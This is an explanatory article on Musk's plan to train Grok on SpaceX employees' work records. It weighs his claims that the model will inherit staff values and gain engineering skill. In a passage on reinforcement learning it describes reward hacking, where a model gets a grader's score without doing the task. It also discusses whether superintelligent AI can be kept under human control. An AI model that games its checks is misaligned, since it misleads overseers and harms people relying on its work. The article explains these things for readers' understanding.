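# Musk's plan to train Grok on the work of SpaceX staff

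## What Musk told SpaceX staff and what the company has disclosed

On 11 August 2026 SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, posted on the social network X a 30-minute video of an all-staff meeting. In the video, Musk told employees that SpaceX would train Grok, its family of AI models, on all of the company's internal information, including their own work.

Musk said the company would use "the sum total of all SpaceX information", according to The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*. He went on: "So in a way, it will be trained on you." Hong (2026) quoted the same sentence in Fortune's *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*. Musk told the employees that they would in effect be "the parents of the AI" and that Grok would take on their ways of thinking and their beliefs, which he considered a good thing. He also called the staff "some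 of the very best humans on Earth", and the technology newsletter Tech Brew noted that he praised their "goodness" as well as their ability. This praise supported his case for the plan, which he presented as a way to give Grok decent values.

Musk also encouraged employees to use the company's AI and so help "make it better", Tech Brew reported. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) described this as a request to test internal Grok tools and give feedback, which is a more ordinary thing for an employer to ask.

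It is not quite certain that the meeting took place on the day SpaceX posted the video. Hong called the meeting "recent" and dated only the post, to the Tuesday morning. The news site Business Insider reported on the meeting on 12 August. A Korean journalist who relayed that report, 박 (2026), in *머스크 "스페이스X·그록 성장 확신…모든 직원, AI의 부모 될 것"*, dated the meeting to 11 August. That date comes from a single second-hand report, and a video posted in the morning could show a meeting from an earlier day.

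Musk also said at the meeting that by September AI would bring in more revenue than everything else SpaceX sells. The Next Web compared this with the second-quarter accounts, which showed revenue of $2.56 billion from AI and $5.25 billion from the rest of the company. AI revenue would therefore have to more than double in a few months.

### From xAI to SpaceX's AI unit

Grok came from xAI, a separate Musk company that started in 2023, according to prospectus text that the news site ChainCatcher reposted. SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) from the financial data firm PitchBook. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June. The former xAI is now SpaceX's AI unit, called SpaceXAI.

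SpaceXAI is the new name of SpaceX's AI business. The Next Web wrongly reported that SpaceX itself had taken the name, while The Information, another technology news site, used it only for the AI business. The unit's own documents support this. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), dated 29 July, lists the provider as xAI LLC of Palo Alto. A similar document dated 12 August lists SpacexAI LLC at the same address, with a footnote giving its former name as xAI LLC. SpaceX continued to report its results as SpaceX.

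This distinction matters because the rocket and satellite engineers whom Musk called parents work for a much older company than the unit that trains Grok. A statement about the unit's employees does not necessarily apply to them.

### The stages of training

A model such as Grok consists of an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers gather a very large collection of text and other data and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This stage uses by far the most data and gives the model most of its general knowledge.

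Some developers follow the initial training with supplemental training, which continues the same process on a smaller, selected set of data, such as medical papers or engineering records. Post-training comes last and shapes how the model behaves. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

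"Trained on you" could refer to any stage of training. An old test report could go into pre-training as one document among billions. A recording of an engineer working through a spreadsheet would be more useful in post-training, as an example for the model to copy. Musk didn't specify a stage in the all-hands remarks that the press quoted, but he had been more specific three weeks earlier.

### The July announcement and how it grew

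On 21 July Musk wrote on X that SpaceX's engineering data would go into the supplemental training of what he called the "2T run". Basenor's *Musk* (2026), from the news desk of a Tesla accessories shop, quotes him calling the data a "massive corpus of world-class engineering data" that he expected to "dramatically improve Grok's engineering capabilities". He excluded material covered by ITAR, the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict the sharing of technical data on defence articles, including many rocket and spacecraft technologies.

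Basenor took "2T" to mean two trillion tokens. *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, took it to mean two trillion parameters, nearly double the number in Grok 4.5, the model then on sale. The second reading is almost certainly right, because xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the text used for that model at more than ten trillion tokens, and it would be odd to train a larger successor on a fifth of that or less. IT之家 also reported that Musk said the new model was in its final stage of training and should be finished within the week.

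Both outlets inferred that ITAR would keep some SpaceX data out of Grok's training, such as engine designs and guidance systems, but that other data could go in, such as manufacturing methods, materials science and some Starlink satellite hardware. Musk did not make this distinction in his post.

Two weeks later, on a 4 August call with investors about the second-quarter results, Musk described a much wider range of data. He said that Grok 5, which "should be out before the end of this year", would take in "the entire corpus of SpaceX data", meaning "all the data that SpaceX has ever produced", built up over a quarter of a century. The quarter-century is rounded up slightly, as the company dates from 2002. Musk expected the result to be "by far the best engineer", and he did not mention ITAR. The quotations come from the transcript that SpaceX (2026) itself published.

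Over three weeks, Musk's description of the material widened from engineering data to all data, and at the all-hands to the thoughts and beliefs of the staff. He may have enlarged the plan or only talked more loosely, and his public statements fit either explanation. The missing ITAR exception probably means little, because ITAR binds SpaceX whether or not Musk mentions it. The change from engineering data to all data matters more, because all data, taken literally, includes personnel files, complaints and private messages between colleagues as well as drawings and test results.

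### What SpaceX has left open

SpaceX has not identified which work records it would use. Work records here means anything employees generate by working, such as documents, code, messages, designs, test logs and recordings of computer use. Hong found no public statement from SpaceX about which categories it would include or how it would handle employees' data, and the company did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Next Web also got no reply, and reported that SpaceX had not said how it would collect the data or whether staff could decline. Tech Brew could not establish whether staff could opt out either.

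The first of these gaps determines whether SpaceX would need to collect new data. If Musk meant the archive of designs, code and test results, SpaceX already has everything it needs, and employees would notice no change in their working day. If he meant recordings of how people use their computers, the company would have to install software to make them. The Next Web assumed he meant recordings, because SpaceX launched Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, on the day it posted the video. That is a reasonable guess about what the company would find useful, but nothing in the quoted remarks refers to recording anyone.

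Other reports have filled the gap differently. Free Press Journal wrote that the plan covered "staff communications", a phrase that does not appear in the quotations from Musk. The same article cited Business Insider's finding that SpaceX had not specified which internal communications, software logs or employee metrics it would use. The Korean report by 박 added data gathered through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Since Starlink is part of SpaceX, "all SpaceX information" would include its records if Musk meant the phrase literally. The report did not specify whether he meant engineering data from the satellites or information about customers. A longer Chinese account of the Business Insider story, IT之家's *马斯克确认准备使用员工数据训练Grok AI* (2026), concluded that there was no clear answer on which employee data SpaceX would use, or how.

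The AI unit has stated in its published training summaries that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. When the August reports appeared, SpaceX had announced no comparable opt-out for its employees.

### The training-content summaries

The closest thing to an official record of what goes into Grok is the summary of training content that the AI unit publishes for models it releases in the European Union, where the law requires one. The unit has issued two versions for Grok 4.5. The first is dated 8 July. The second, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), also covers Grok 4.6 and is dated 12 August, the day after SpaceX posted the all-hands video. The unit released Grok 4.6 that same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

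In both versions, the unit gave publicly available internet material as the main source: scientific text, legal and official documents, source code, and social media posts. It gave quantities only in broad bands. Besides the ten trillion or more tokens of text, it declared over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. It also listed licensed data, private datasets from third parties, conversations with users, and synthetic data, which AI models generate for training. Neither version lists SpaceX's engineering records.

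The August form includes a few details that the earlier one did not. One is that the unit used "anonymized Cursor workflow data" in the extra training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. Cursor is an AI coding tool, and SpaceX was then buying the company behind it. In another addition, the unit wrote that it creates data "through employees and tutors" where suitable data do not already exist.

This differs from the August plan because the unit was describing people who write new training material to fill gaps, rather than the reuse of existing data such as an engineer's old test logs. The tutors are probably the team described in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), a June report on hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. The employees are presumably the unit's own, since the form covers SpacexAI LLC and not the whole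 of SpaceX. Bloomberg's report also shows that the two workforces had begun to mix before Musk announced anything, since the training team's new head, Jack Garabedian, came from Starlink, where he had been an engineer.

Some of the other entries are broad enough to include SpaceX records without naming them. Both versions list "internally generated data" without explanation. SpaceX is a separate legal entity from SpacexAI LLC, so the unit might conceivably have counted its parent's files among its private datasets from third parties. Employees who used Grok at Musk's request may also have generated data that falls under the user data entry, which covers interactions with the model, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The forms don't give enough detail to confirm or rule out any of this.

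The data collection dates don't establish whether either model was trained on the work of SpaceX staff. The unit gave June 2026 as the latest month of data collection for both models, which is before Musk's July post. But that limit applies to when the unit acquired the data, so a 2010 test log acquired in May 2026 would fall within it. The unit also said that it continuously refines the model on new data after that month.

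A source's absence from the form also does not prove that the unit didn't use it. IT之家 reported in July that Cursor's data had already gone into Grok 4.5, but the unit did not name Cursor in the first version of the summary. If IT之家 was right, the summary omitted a distinctive and commercially important source for five weeks.

Grok 4.6 is unlikely to have been trained on much of SpaceX's engineering data. SpaceXAI says it built the model by further post-training and fine-tuning a saved copy of Grok 4.5, whereas Musk had promised the data for the supplemental training of a model about twice the size. IT之家 had reported a general expectation that this larger model would be released as Grok 4.6, but that turned out to be wrong. On the investor call eight days before Grok 4.6 was released, Musk mentioned SpaceX's data only in connection with Grok 5.

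### Grok 4.7 and Grok 5

The AI unit released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes it as using "a new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6, meaning the model before post-training. That is consistent with the "2T run" of July, although the unit did not give the number of parameters. If that run produced the new base model, and if Musk's July plan went ahead, Grok 4.7 is the first model trained on SpaceX engineering data.

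Nothing in the announcement confirms this. The unit mentioned a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks that take many hours to complete, and training to work with Grok Bot. It did not discuss where the data for the new base model came from, but this omission is not very informative because the page is a product launch that consists mostly of prices and test scores.

Grok 4.7's score on EEBench, a test of electrical engineering, is weak evidence that SpaceX's data had any effect on the model. Grok 4.7 scored 64.0%, against 53.0% for Grok 4.6 and 56.4% for Fable 5.1, a model from the rival developer Anthropic. But Grok's scores also rose in fields where rocket data could hardly help, from 48.5% to 56.7% on a test of clinical reasoning and from 15.8% to 19.6% on a test of legal work. A larger model with more reinforcement learning would account for gains in all these fields.

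Musk's own statements are also somewhat inconsistent. In July he linked the data to a model that was days from completion. In August he discussed Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 without mentioning SpaceX's data, which he brought up only with Grok 5. He may have meant that a first portion of engineering data would be used in the summer and the whole corpus later, or the July plan may have been delayed. The two summaries and the launch announcement for Grok 4.7 don't resolve this, and none of them confirms that SpaceX's work records have gone into any version of Grok.

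Musk's timetable also deserves some caution. On the August call he expected Grok 4.6 in about a week, which proved correct, and Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks, but it took nearly seven. He gave the end of 2026 as the date for Grok 5. Grok 5's training-content summary would be the natural place for the company to disclose 25 years of SpaceX data, but the form calls mainly for general descriptions, and the AI unit has so far used phrases as broad as "internally generated data".

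## Musk's argument that Grok will inherit good values from staff

Musk's praise of SpaceX staff at the August all-hands was part of an argument about safety. At the same meeting he repeated an old worry, which IT之家 relayed from Business Insider, that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) could be dangerous if its aims differed from ours. Training Grok on the staff was part of his answer. He did not set the argument out in steps, but his remarks there and in earlier interviews imply five:

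1. SpaceX employees are both capable and good people.
2. Their work records express their values.
3. Training on those records passes the values to Grok.
4. The values last through the later stages of training and guide what Grok does.
5. An AI that holds these values is safer for everyone, including people outside SpaceX.

Experiments can test whether training transfers values and whether they last. The rest is largely a matter of judgement.

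The argument is most convincing as a comparison between SpaceX's records and Grok's main source so far, the public internet, including social media posts. A test report by an engineer whose rocket will explode if the report is wrong seems a better example of honesty than most of what is online. Musk argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who make working technology have to be "extremely truth-seeking", because with an error in the design "the rocket will blow up". On this view, SpaceX's archive holds a quarter of a century of people proposing designs, finding out what was wrong with them and explaining the errors to their colleagues.

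This version of the argument requires only that SpaceX employees' records show more care for truth and for consequences than the average web page does, which is plausible. Musk's own claim, that the staff are among the best people alive, is much stronger.

### Musk's earlier views on AI and values

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he planned to build "a good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe, Fortune (2023) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and do the tasks that people can. His reasoning, as he explained it to Patel, was that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one full of rocks. He argued that it would also have to be truthful, since a deluded mind cannot understand anything. Musk was still using truthfulness as a selling point in July 2026,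 when he described Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop*.

He has compared AI to a child for about as long. In July 2024 he joked on X that raising a child is "18 years of prompt engineering" (a prompt is the text a user gives an AI model), NDTV reported. A year later he likened Grok 4 to a "super-genius child" who needed to learn truthfulness and a sense of honour, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Hints at Kid-Friendly Version of AI Chatbot Grok*. He made the comparison most fully on 28 April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded. He said that nobody can control a very smart child once it grows up, but that parents can instil honesty, integrity and goodness, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

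That testimony helped his case, in which he presented himself as a defender of AI safety. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But he had told Patel much the same about control and values two months earlier, so he probably means it. He is less consistent about the degree of danger. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026), but *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) quoted him as expecting it to be "most likely" good.

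The child comparison depends on a pessimistic assumption. Musk told Patel it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over AI vastly more intelligent than people. If so, only an AI's values protect us from it, so their source matters a great deal. Others reject the assumption. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted a reply from Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI. Bensinger pointed out that people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

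Musk's theory about curiosity also has a gap, thezvi argued, because an AI that wants to know where humanity will go can answer the question most easily if the answer is "nowhere". Patel argued in the interview that a person can be rigorous about nature and still serve terrible ends, since Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics. Musk replied that he was talking about probabilities and that trying was better than not trying.

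The August plan could partly fill this gap. SpaceX flies astronauts, and a model that picked up its engineers' concern for the crew would have a reason to protect people besides finding them interesting. Musk did not make this connection in the remarks quoted in the press, but it is the best reason to regard the plan as an addition to his earlier theory.

### Learning from conduct and learning from a text

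The other main way to give a model values is to write them down and train the model to follow them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the fullest example on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have, and is written mainly for Claude to read. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. Usually, in this kind of ranking, a model produces several answers to the same question, a second model judges which best fits the text, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

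The constitution contains few strict rules. Askell and colleagues wrote that rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but that no set of rules covers every situation. They therefore preferred to explain their reasons and cultivate judgement, keeping absolute prohibitions for a few extreme dangers such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but the company dropped that format because it came to believe that a model can apply a principle to new cases only if it understands why the principle matters.

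Microsoft has put more weight on limits. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a plan for AI that serves people and "keep[s] humanity in control", with no unbounded systems acting on their own. The company has formed a team to build systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one field. These limits would give people some protection even if a model's values turned out badly.

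Grok could learn things from staff conduct that neither document contains. A written instruction to be honest does not specify how much evidence an engineer needs before approving a valve, or how a junior employee should tell a senior one that a calculation is wrong. Thousands of real cases might teach this better than any description. Conduct also shows what people do when honesty is difficult, which can't be learned from a text that shows only what its writers approve of.

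A text can cover situations that never arise in a rocket factory, such as a grieving user or a request for help with a weapon. It can give reasons, which work records often omit because colleagues already know them. It can also set which values take priority when they conflict. Askell and colleagues put acceptance of human oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments because training is imperfect and people need to be able to find and correct a model whose values have come out wrong. Musk's argument has no such fallback. He told Patel that he wants better tools for tracing a model's mistakes to the stage of training that caused them, but these would help only while people can still act on what the tools find.

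A written text also gives outsiders a standard for judging a model. If Claude behaves badly, anyone can compare its behaviour with what Anthropic said it wanted, and Anthropic has promised to report such differences. Nobody outside SpaceX could check whether Grok had come to resemble the company's staff.

Developers can use both methods, and every large model already learns a good deal from human writing before anyone trains it towards a constitution. Musk posted in January 2026 that "Grok should have a moral constitution," according to The Independent's *Elon Musk insists ‘Grok should have a moral constitution’*. Sharma (2026), in *"Grok should have a moral constitution," says Elon Musk after global backlash*, linked the post to the outcry over sexual images that people had made with Grok. Musk did not mention a constitution in the quoted remarks from the all-hands, but if he still wants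 one, the staff's records might supply examples of the conduct it describes.

### Whose values Grok would inherit

SpaceX's employees are not representative of people in general. The company hires them for technical skill, and ITAR largely restricts its rocket work to US citizens, permanent residents and a few other groups. They have also chosen to work for Musk, which many people with the same skills would not do. Thezvi summarised Musk's account of how he manages them: he looks for exceptional ability, judges people by what they deliver, insists on "a maniacal sense of urgency" and sets deadlines that he expects to miss about half the time.

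These habits have produced very good rockets, but they could be poor ones for an AI that advises doctors or runs other companies' software, where a failed attempt may hurt somebody who never agreed to a test. Thezvi went further and called the approach "almost optimized to get us all killed" when applied to AI. The verdict is harsh, but the underlying worry is reasonable. Musk's argument uses "good people" to mean people who are good in general, while the company selects people who are good at a particular kind of work.

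Musk's argument is harder to make for beliefs than for habits. He said he was glad that Grok would inherit what the staff believe. By contrast, Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, called her own political opinions a potential source of bias that it would be wrong to train into a model, in a post that thezvi quoted. One reason for such caution is that a model talks with many people at once, as Askell and colleagues noted in the constitution, so even a slight push towards its own opinions could influence a whole society in a way that one person's opinions rarely do.

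The best reply is that every model has somebody's values. Axios explained in *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) that training data always over-represents some people's perspectives and under-represents others'. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's constitution is meant to instil the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. That document has two lead authors and many contributors, whereas SpaceX's records come from many thousands of people, including technicians, welders and accountants. And the values that matter most for safety, such as honesty and not hurting people, are so widely shared that it may not matter much whose records Grok learns them from.

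This reply answers anyone who demands a neutral source of values, since none exists, but it is a weaker defence of this particular source. The public can read Claude's constitution and argue with any sentence in it, but they cannot read SpaceX's archive. The archive also mixes honesty and care with opinions about politics, regulators and Mars, and someone has to decide what to keep. According to Axios, Musk promised in June 2025 to retrain Grok to give answers more to his liking. Grok might therefore end up with only the staff values that Musk approves of.

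Musk has also taken a narrow view of who should write down an AI's values. In a February 2026 exchange about a constitution for Grok, which thezvi quoted, he wrote that people without children "lack a stake in the future". SpaceX must employ many such people. If childlessness disqualifies someone from writing Grok's constitution, it is hard to see why Grok should inherit the beliefs of childless engineers. Askell replied that a stake in the future can come from caring about people in general, which is a better basis for Musk's plan than his own position.

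### What employees value and what SpaceX rewards

People at work do what their employer pays for. An engineer's messages may be polite because rudeness is bad for a career, and a report may be optimistic because the boss wants a launch in March. A model trained on these messages and reports could learn how to please a demanding manager.

When Patel raised the example of scientists under the Nazis and the Soviets, Musk answered, "If you're stuck in some system, it doesn't mean you believe in that system." His example was Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and later for the United States. SpaceX employees are in a very different position because they can resign. But if von Braun's work did not reveal his beliefs, an ordinary engineer's work may not reveal much about theirs.

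Musk also seems to recognise that flattery is a problem inside his own companies. According to thezvi, he allows no advance preparation for technical reviews because employees would otherwise "glaze", or flatter, him. Much of a company's archive is the kind of prepared material he distrusts. Thezvi also quoted an anonymous former xAI employee, who said of the culture there, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." This is one unhappy person's account of xAI and may not apply to SpaceX.

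Some of what people value also leaves no record. An engineer who turns down a project on principle may not appear in its files, and one who resigns over a safety dispute stops producing records. The archive therefore over-represents people who stayed and agreed.

In Musk's defence, everyone acts under some set of incentives, so the pressures of work don't stop staff records from revealing character. An employee who reports a defect on the eve of a launch shows something about their character because the incentives favoured staying quiet. Testing also limits flattery, since an engine that performs well only in the slides will fail on the test stand. Work records are therefore probably good evidence of technical honesty, but poor evidence of kindness, fairness or respect for people outside the company, because no comparable test exposes failures there.

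Askell and colleagues at Anthropic believe that training Claude even in narrow behaviour often changes how it sees itself more broadly. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic. A model that followed the rule even when it did no good might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. If they are right, Musk has grounds to expect that engineering records could shape Grok's character as well as its skills. But Grok might learn from the same records that it is the sort of colleague who admits mistakes, or that it is the sort who delivers whatever the boss asks for.

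### Whether the staff would be Grok's parents

Parents choose many of the lessons, watch how the child responds and correct the child for years. When an expectant parent asked Musk for advice in 2024, he told them to be "super careful about what schools teach your kids", according to NDTV. SpaceX's employees would have no comparable role, because others would select the records, set the goals of training and decide whether the finished model was good enough to release. It is not known whether employees could decline to take part.

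The people who choose what Grok is taught work in the AI unit, and they include the training team that Bloomberg described. They and Musk fit the role of parents better than the wider staff, who are more like ancestors because they pass things on without choosing what to pass on.

A defender could answer that real parents don't control much either. They don't choose the genes they pass on, and their children copy what they see at home, including things their parents wish they wouldn't. Musk's own word, "inherit", fits this unplanned influence. On this reading the comparison is fair, and even modest, because Musk is claiming only that Grok will resemble the people whose work it learns from.

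But a parent who passes on a bad temper can still notice it and step in. Comparing Grok to a child also leaves out that children are born with a capacity for attachment and sympathy, which teaching them to be good builds on. Grok doesn't start with that capacity, so good examples might do less for it than for a child.

The word "parents" also implies that the staff are responsible for how Grok behaves. If it behaves badly, people may reasonably ask what the staff taught it, even though they would have had no power to prevent the result. Employees who test Grok and report its mistakes, as Musk requested, would come closer to the role he described if the AI unit acts on their corrections.

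## The argument that company records will make Grok more capable

Musk also had a commercial reason for the plan. Hong reported that Musk told the all-hands meeting that SpaceX employs some of the strongest engineers in the world and that their knowledge could make Grok a better model. This claim about Grok is easier to check than the one about values, because anyone can give a model an engineering problem and see whether the answer works.

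The argument starts from a shortage of data. AI companies have "exhausted the readily available internet", according to The Next Web, so a developer who wants a better model has to find material elsewhere. "Exhausted" is a little strong. SpaceXAI stated in its August training summary that its crawler was still collecting web pages in June 2026, and that it also has its models write synthetic data for subjects where specialised material is scarce. But new web pages mostly resemble old ones, and synthetic data cannot supply real test results that nobody has published.

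Basenor made the longest argument that SpaceX has engineering data its rivals lack. SpaceX designs a part, simulates it, builds it, flies it, studies the data and redesigns it, so its records connect decisions with their consequences. Textbooks rarely make that connection, and companies seldom publish their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic can use the same internet as SpaceX, but they have no rocket factory to produce such records. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported that Musk called the training corpus strong and unique and said he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 in real-world engineering. Some investors agree, including Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management. He predicted in August that Grok would take the lead by January and that SpaceX's engineering data would further boost later models, according to Benzinga's *Elon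 Musk May Have a New AI Powerhouse on His Hands* (2026).

The records could also help train AI agents. An agent that does office work has to learn the steps people take to produce a document, but the web has many finished documents and few recordings of people making them. The Next Web connected this with Musk's revenue forecast, arguing that SpaceX needs agents it can sell and that its staff can supply the examples of people at work needed to train them.

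This shows that SpaceX's records are scarce, but not that they are useful. Most of Grok's customers do not build rockets, so the argument works only if training on SpaceX's problems also makes Grok better at other kinds of work.

### How work records become training material

Suppose that a bracket for fixing a Starlink dish to a roof cracks in a vibration test. An engineer examines it and finds that the crack began at a sharp inside corner, where stress concentrates. She gives the corner a larger radius and sends a new bracket for testing, and it passes. The case leaves behind a drawing, a stress calculation, a test log, some messages, a failure report and a revised drawing. (The example is invented, and the part is a humble one because ITAR would probably keep a rocket engine's records out.)

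The simplest use of these documents is supplemental training. The developer converts them to text, removes duplicates and restricted material, and has the model predict them token by token, as in pre-training. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the failure report describes the crack and then names the cause, the penalty for the word that names the cause is about 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% chance and about 0.7 if the model gave it a 50% chance. Over thousands of failure reports, the model can reduce its average penalty by learning how the position of a crack relates to its cause. It can also do so by memorising the reports, but that helps only with those reports.

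A failure report also leaves out most of the work that led to its conclusion. Earlier wrong guesses may be recorded only in messages and discarded drawings, which may therefore be more useful to a developer than the report. These messages and drawings are also the records that employees are most likely to think of as private.

Demonstration data records the steps people take as they do a task. If the company had recorded the engineer's screen, each image could be paired with what she did next, such as opening the drawing, selecting the corner, typing a new radius or running the stress simulation again. The model then learns to predict the next action from the screen, much as it learned to predict the next word. Meta collected clicks, keystrokes and screenshots from its employees for this purpose. When a model only copies people, its errors build up. One wrong click can take it to a screen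 the engineer never saw, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back.

Reinforcement learning can use the same case as an exercise. The developer restores the files to the day before the redesign, gives the model the cracked bracket and asks for a better one. A program then checks whether the simulated stress is below the limit, the bracket is still light enough and the screw holes still line up. If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the software makes the choices in each successful attempt more likely, in proportion to its margin of 0.75 above the average, and those in each failed attempt less likely, in proportion to its shortfall of 0.25. The model doesn't need to see how the engineer did it, but her bracket is still useful because it proves that the problem can be solved.

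The checking program is the difficult part because a simulation is an approximation. A model that makes thousands of attempts may find a bracket that passes the simulation but would crack on a real roof. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task.

The AI unit has already turned some of its own work into such exercises, though it presents them as tests, not training. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026), the technical description of Grok 4.6, includes a test called InferenceEval, made from real changes to the software that runs Grok for customers. For each task, the model gets a copy of the code from before a change and has to write a working version of that change. Hidden tests check the result, and a patch that fails a wider check of the whole system scores zero. Grok 4.6 scored 46.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.1% and Anthropic's Opus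 5 at 43.0%.

Software suits this kind of training because a computer can run it and test whether it works. Hardware is harder, but some hardware work can be graded the same way, and the AI unit trained Grok 4.6 on purpose-built exercises in computer-aided design. Much of what makes a good engineer is harder to grade, such as deciding that a test was badly designed or that nobody needs the part.

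Musk's July post mentioned only supplemental training. That would be the easiest way to use the archive, since the documents already exist, but it would probably teach an agent the least about how to carry out a task.

### Cursor's data and Grok Bot

The closest test of the idea is Cursor, an AI coding tool. Programmers use it to write and correct software with a model's help, so its records can include what they asked for, what the model suggested and what happened next. The records come from many companies, in a field where success is easy to check.

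Some of the people whose expertise is now supposed to improve Grok preferred its competitors. SpaceX was in a weak position when it pursued Cursor. Some of its engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were better, and some xAI staff were coding with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), published in April.

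Soon after its listing in June, SpaceX exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. In mid-August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) still described SpaceX as having agreed to the purchase, but by 21 September *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) counted Cursor among the company's recent acquisitions. The deal probably closed between those dates, although press reports were imprecise and an earlier Axios story had treated the purchase as done in July.

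The two companies shared data before the deal closed. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was the first model the AI unit trained with Cursor. "A lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training," Musk wrote of the underlying model in a post reproduced on the website Backlist. In *Model Drop*, the newsletter writer handyai put the amount at trillions of tokens of developer interaction data. Cursor's share of the training data is unknown because the AI unit declared only that Grok 4.5's text came to more than ten trillion tokens.

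Grok improved a great deal. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. That was 16 points more than Grok 4.3 and put it in fourth place (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). Grok 4.6 scored 61 five weeks later, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

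Cursor's data may not explain all of this improvement, because other parts of the training changed too. Grok 4.5 also went through reinforcement learning on tasks from data science, finance and law. For Grok 4.6, the AI unit used a longer run of supplemental training, data written by its own models, "high-quality engineering data" and a better training method, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026).

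The gains from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 don't clearly point to Cursor as the cause either. On CursorBench, a test made from tasks like those in the Cursor tool, the score rose only from 66.7% to 69.9%. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, it rose from 47.1% to 57.5%. If records of programming were the main cause, we would expect a larger gain on the programming test. Coding skill may have carried over to office tasks, since agents often write small programs to handle spreadsheets, but the extra training on office work is a more direct explanation.

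Cursor withdrew its CursorBench results from the launch of Grok 4.5 after disclosing that a copy of its own code had accidentally entered the training data, handyai reported. A model trained on the code behind a test may score well because it has memorized that code. SpaceX would have the same difficulty if it trained Grok on its whole archive and then tested it on old SpaceX problems. To avoid this, it would have to keep some cases out of the training data or write new ones.

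Even on the most favourable reading, the Cursor example supports only part of Musk's case. Cursor's records came from a very large number of programmers working on different kinds of software, which makes general lessons easier to learn, whereas SpaceX's come from one company with its own methods, part numbers and strong house style.

Recordings of staff at work would be most useful for Grok Bot. According to The Next Web, each agent has its own computer in the cloud and signs in to applications to complete multi-step tasks. Deutscher described the harness, the software around Grok Bot, as a set of tools that lets Grok 4.7 divide a job among several agents, which work in parallel and check each other's output. The AI unit did not say that it used recordings of SpaceX employees to train Grok 4.7 for this harness. An agent can also learn from paid demonstrators or from graded exercises that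 involve no recordings.

### Grok 4.7 against its rivals

Grok 4.7 is the first version that Musk promised would benefit from SpaceX's own data. On the investor call of 4 August, he mentioned the data only for Grok 5. The following week, Axios reported, he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after additional training on a large store of this data. The Standard reported that Musk put the model's size at 2.1 trillion parameters, which fits the "2T run" he had announced in July. It is therefore fairly likely that some SpaceX engineering data went into Grok 4.7, though the launch material does not mention any.

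Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* gives the results below. All are percentages except those for AA-Briefcase, which are ratings like those used in chess.

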